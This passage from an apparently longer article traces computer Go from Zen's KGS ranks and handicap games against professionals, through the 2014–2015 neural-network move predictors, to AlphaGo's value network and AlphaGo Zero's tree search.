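At first there was little evidence for Zen's 7 dan rank. Members of yoyoma's thread pointed out that most of the games were handicap games against low dan players, with only one even game against a 7 dan. Within three days, though, Zen had also beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, one of them the European professional Pavol Lisy, who played without komi. This account ran on a server with 20 to 24 cores, about as many as Zen had used against Takemiya in 2012, so extra cores explain little of the gain.

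Handicap games against professionals show even less progress. Each March from 2013, the two best programs in a Japanese tournament, the UEC Cup, played a 9 dan professional. *Densei matches* records the results:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Stones | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 | won by 2½ points |
| 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio | 4 | lost |
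| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 | won by 2½ points |
| 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto | 4 | lost |
| 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 | won |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 | lost |
| 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 | won by 4½ points |
| 2016 | DarkForest | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 | lost |

Lee and colleagues describe four stones as a barrier that the strongest programs couldn't get past between 2012 and 2015.

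Zen won five of six four-stone games against professionals in 2012, but only one of the seven that computer-go.info clearly attributes to it from 2013 to 2015. Zen probably didn't become weaker, since its KGS rank didn't fall. More likely its 2012 results were lucky, or professionals had learned how to play against it. Over both periods it won six of 13, which suggests a strength of 4 or 5 dan throughout.

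The programs look better in games played without a handicap against strong amateurs. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Zen also lost two games to the Hungarian 5 dan Rita Pocsai that year but won two of three against a Taiwanese 6 dan. These scores put Zen at roughly European 4 or 5 dan, one or two grades above its level against Tromp in January 2012. With so few games, the estimate could easily be off by a grade.

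There is no sign of faster progress on the 9×9 board, where Zen lost all four of its even games against two professionals in February 2014.

The evidence fits slow progress of a quarter to half a grade a year better than a complete halt. A graph of handicap matches alone would look flat, partly because a one-grade gain is hard to see in a handful of games.

### What people expected

When Zen reached 6 dan, yoyoma asked forum members how long a program would need to reach a consistent 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years. Nobody chose three to five years, which turned out to be the correct answer. One member wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. Another thought further progress depended on a new breakthrough.

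Programmers were more cautious about professional strength. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional in an even full-board game.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the recent progress to more and better Go knowledge in the tree and the playouts, and reports that many in the field considered this knowledge the main bottleneck. Programs needed it to choose the few moves worth searching and to judge who was ahead in the resulting positions. Learned patterns helped programs choose moves but were often wrong, and programs still relied on playouts to judge positions, even though playouts made errors in local fights.

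### Better judgement of moves

The first of these judgements improved at the end of 2014, when two groups independently trained deep convolutional neural networks to predict strong players' moves. Such a network receives the board as a stack of 19×19 grids that mark, for example, the black stones, the white stones and each block's number of liberties. Each layer calculates new values for every point from the values around it in the layer below. Maddison and colleagues used a first layer that covered 5×5 areas and eleven more that covered 3×3 areas, so stones up to 13 lines away could affect the network's rating of a move. Crazy Stone's playout patterns in 2007 had covered only the eight neighbouring points.

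Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network in four days on a single graphics chip. It predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games between strong KGS players. They withheld the previous moves from the network because it could otherwise score well just by preferring points near the last move. Maddison and colleagues gave their 12-layer network the previous moves and trained it on about 27 million positions from KGS. It predicted 55.2% of moves. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6 dan amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions, give or take about six percentage points.

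Networks that predicted moves slightly better played much better. The table shows how networks of different sizes did against GNU Go when they played their first choice of move without any search.

| Network of Maddison and colleagues | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
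| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The smallest network predicted moves slightly better than Coulom's patterns had in 2007, and it was about as hopeless a player as he had found his own predictor to be. The largest network was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. A player makes more than 100 moves in a full-board game and can lose it with one blunder, so a predictor is useful only if even its wrong guesses are reasonable moves.

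The same network won 47% of its games against Pachi when Pachi used 10,000 playouts per move, but only 11% when Pachi used 100,000. Clark and Storkey didn't test their network against Pachi, but it won 12% to 14% of its games against Fuego, which had ten seconds a move on two threads.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described a much stronger player, built for Facebook. Tian and Zhu trained the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, which raised its win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. They also used more filters and trained their best version, darkfores2, on professional games. It predicted about 57% of moves correctly, only two percentage points more than the network of Maddison and colleagues, but it won 94% of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts and 73% with 100,000.

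The neural network darkfores2 held a 3 dan rank on KGS without looking ahead. In 2010, Zen needed several thousand playouts per move to hold the same rank. The network still made elementary mistakes in capturing races and sometimes failed to give a group two eyes.

### Putting the networks into the tree

A good predictor lets the tree search concentrate on a few moves. Maddison and colleagues' network ranked the expert's move in its top ten 94% of the time. Searching four moves ahead with ten candidates per position leaves 10,000 sequences out of billions. If misses are independent, those 10,000 include the whole expert sequence about 78% of the time (0.94⁴).

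Tian and Zhu's tests show the benefit of an even narrower search. With 1,000 playouts per move, darkfores2 with tree search beat the network alone in 63% of games when it considered up to 20 moves at a position, and in 79% when it considered three. With 75,000 playouts and 44 graphics chips, it held 5 dan on KGS. The search therefore raised its rank by about two grades, to the level of the best MCTS programs.

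That was still no higher than Zen's level in 2012. The three candidate moves sometimes didn't include the only one that would save or kill a group, and the search still depended on playouts to judge who was ahead.

### AlphaGo judges positions without playing them out

DeepMind's AlphaGo added the missing judgement. It combined a move predictor with a value network, which estimates from the position alone which side will win. Lee and colleagues call the value network the key to AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from games that AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, 5–0 in even games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

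For each new position in the tree, AlphaGo used a weighted average of the two judgements:

value = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of a playout, and λ sets the weight of the playouts. Take the safe white group from the previous section that dies in 40% of playouts. If the value network puts the danger at 10% and λ is 0.5, the program's estimate averages 25%. That is still wrong, but less so, and the two methods seldom make the same mistakes.

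Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's parts separately. The move predictor without search played about as well as MCTS programs that ran thousands of playouts per move. A search that used only playouts and simple patterns, like the older programs, was weaker than Zen and Crazy Stone, so AlphaGo's advantage didn't come from unusually good playouts. Adding the move predictor made that search stronger than any earlier program. Replacing the playouts with the value network made it weaker, but still stronger than any earlier program. The full combination of move predictor, playouts and value network was far stronger than either version.

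AlphaGo was about five grades stronger than the two best MCTS programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 even games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. Yoyoma also lists AlphaGo's win rates when it gave four stones: 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Four stones are worth about three and a half grades by Wedd's rates, and winning well over half the games at that handicap adds one or two more. At a quarter of a grade a year, the two MCTS programs would have needed about twenty years to catch up.

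Other programmers couldn't easily copy the value network. Lee and colleagues estimated that a team with four graphics chips would need about a year to train AlphaGo's networks and more than six years to generate the training positions. The Japanese company Dwango supplied the Zen team's hardware. By late August 2016, according to *Zen19K 8d* (2016), Zen had a value network and had reached 8 dan on KGS, seven months after reaching 7 dan. That month, a version without a value network or graphics chips lost to Zhou Junxun with a two-stone handicap. Later in the year, Zen won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, the 9 dan who had beaten Crazy Stone with three stones in 2015.

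### The tree outlasted the playouts

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, dropped playouts altogether. It learned only from games against itself, and a single network supplied both the move probabilities and the value of each position. It kept the tree. In its descent, it scored each move with a relative of the UCT formula:

score = Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N, N_total and c have the same roles as in UCT. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. An untried move with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 5, while one with a probability of 1% gets 0.1. The program may never try the second move unless the others turn out badly, so it no longer needs a separate rule such as progressive widening.

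Strong Go programs still work this way. KataGo, a free program that can beat top professionals, had a new release in August 2026 and searches a tree with a network trained on self-play. It grows its tree in the same steps as Crazy Stone in 2006, but uses the network's estimate instead of a playout.
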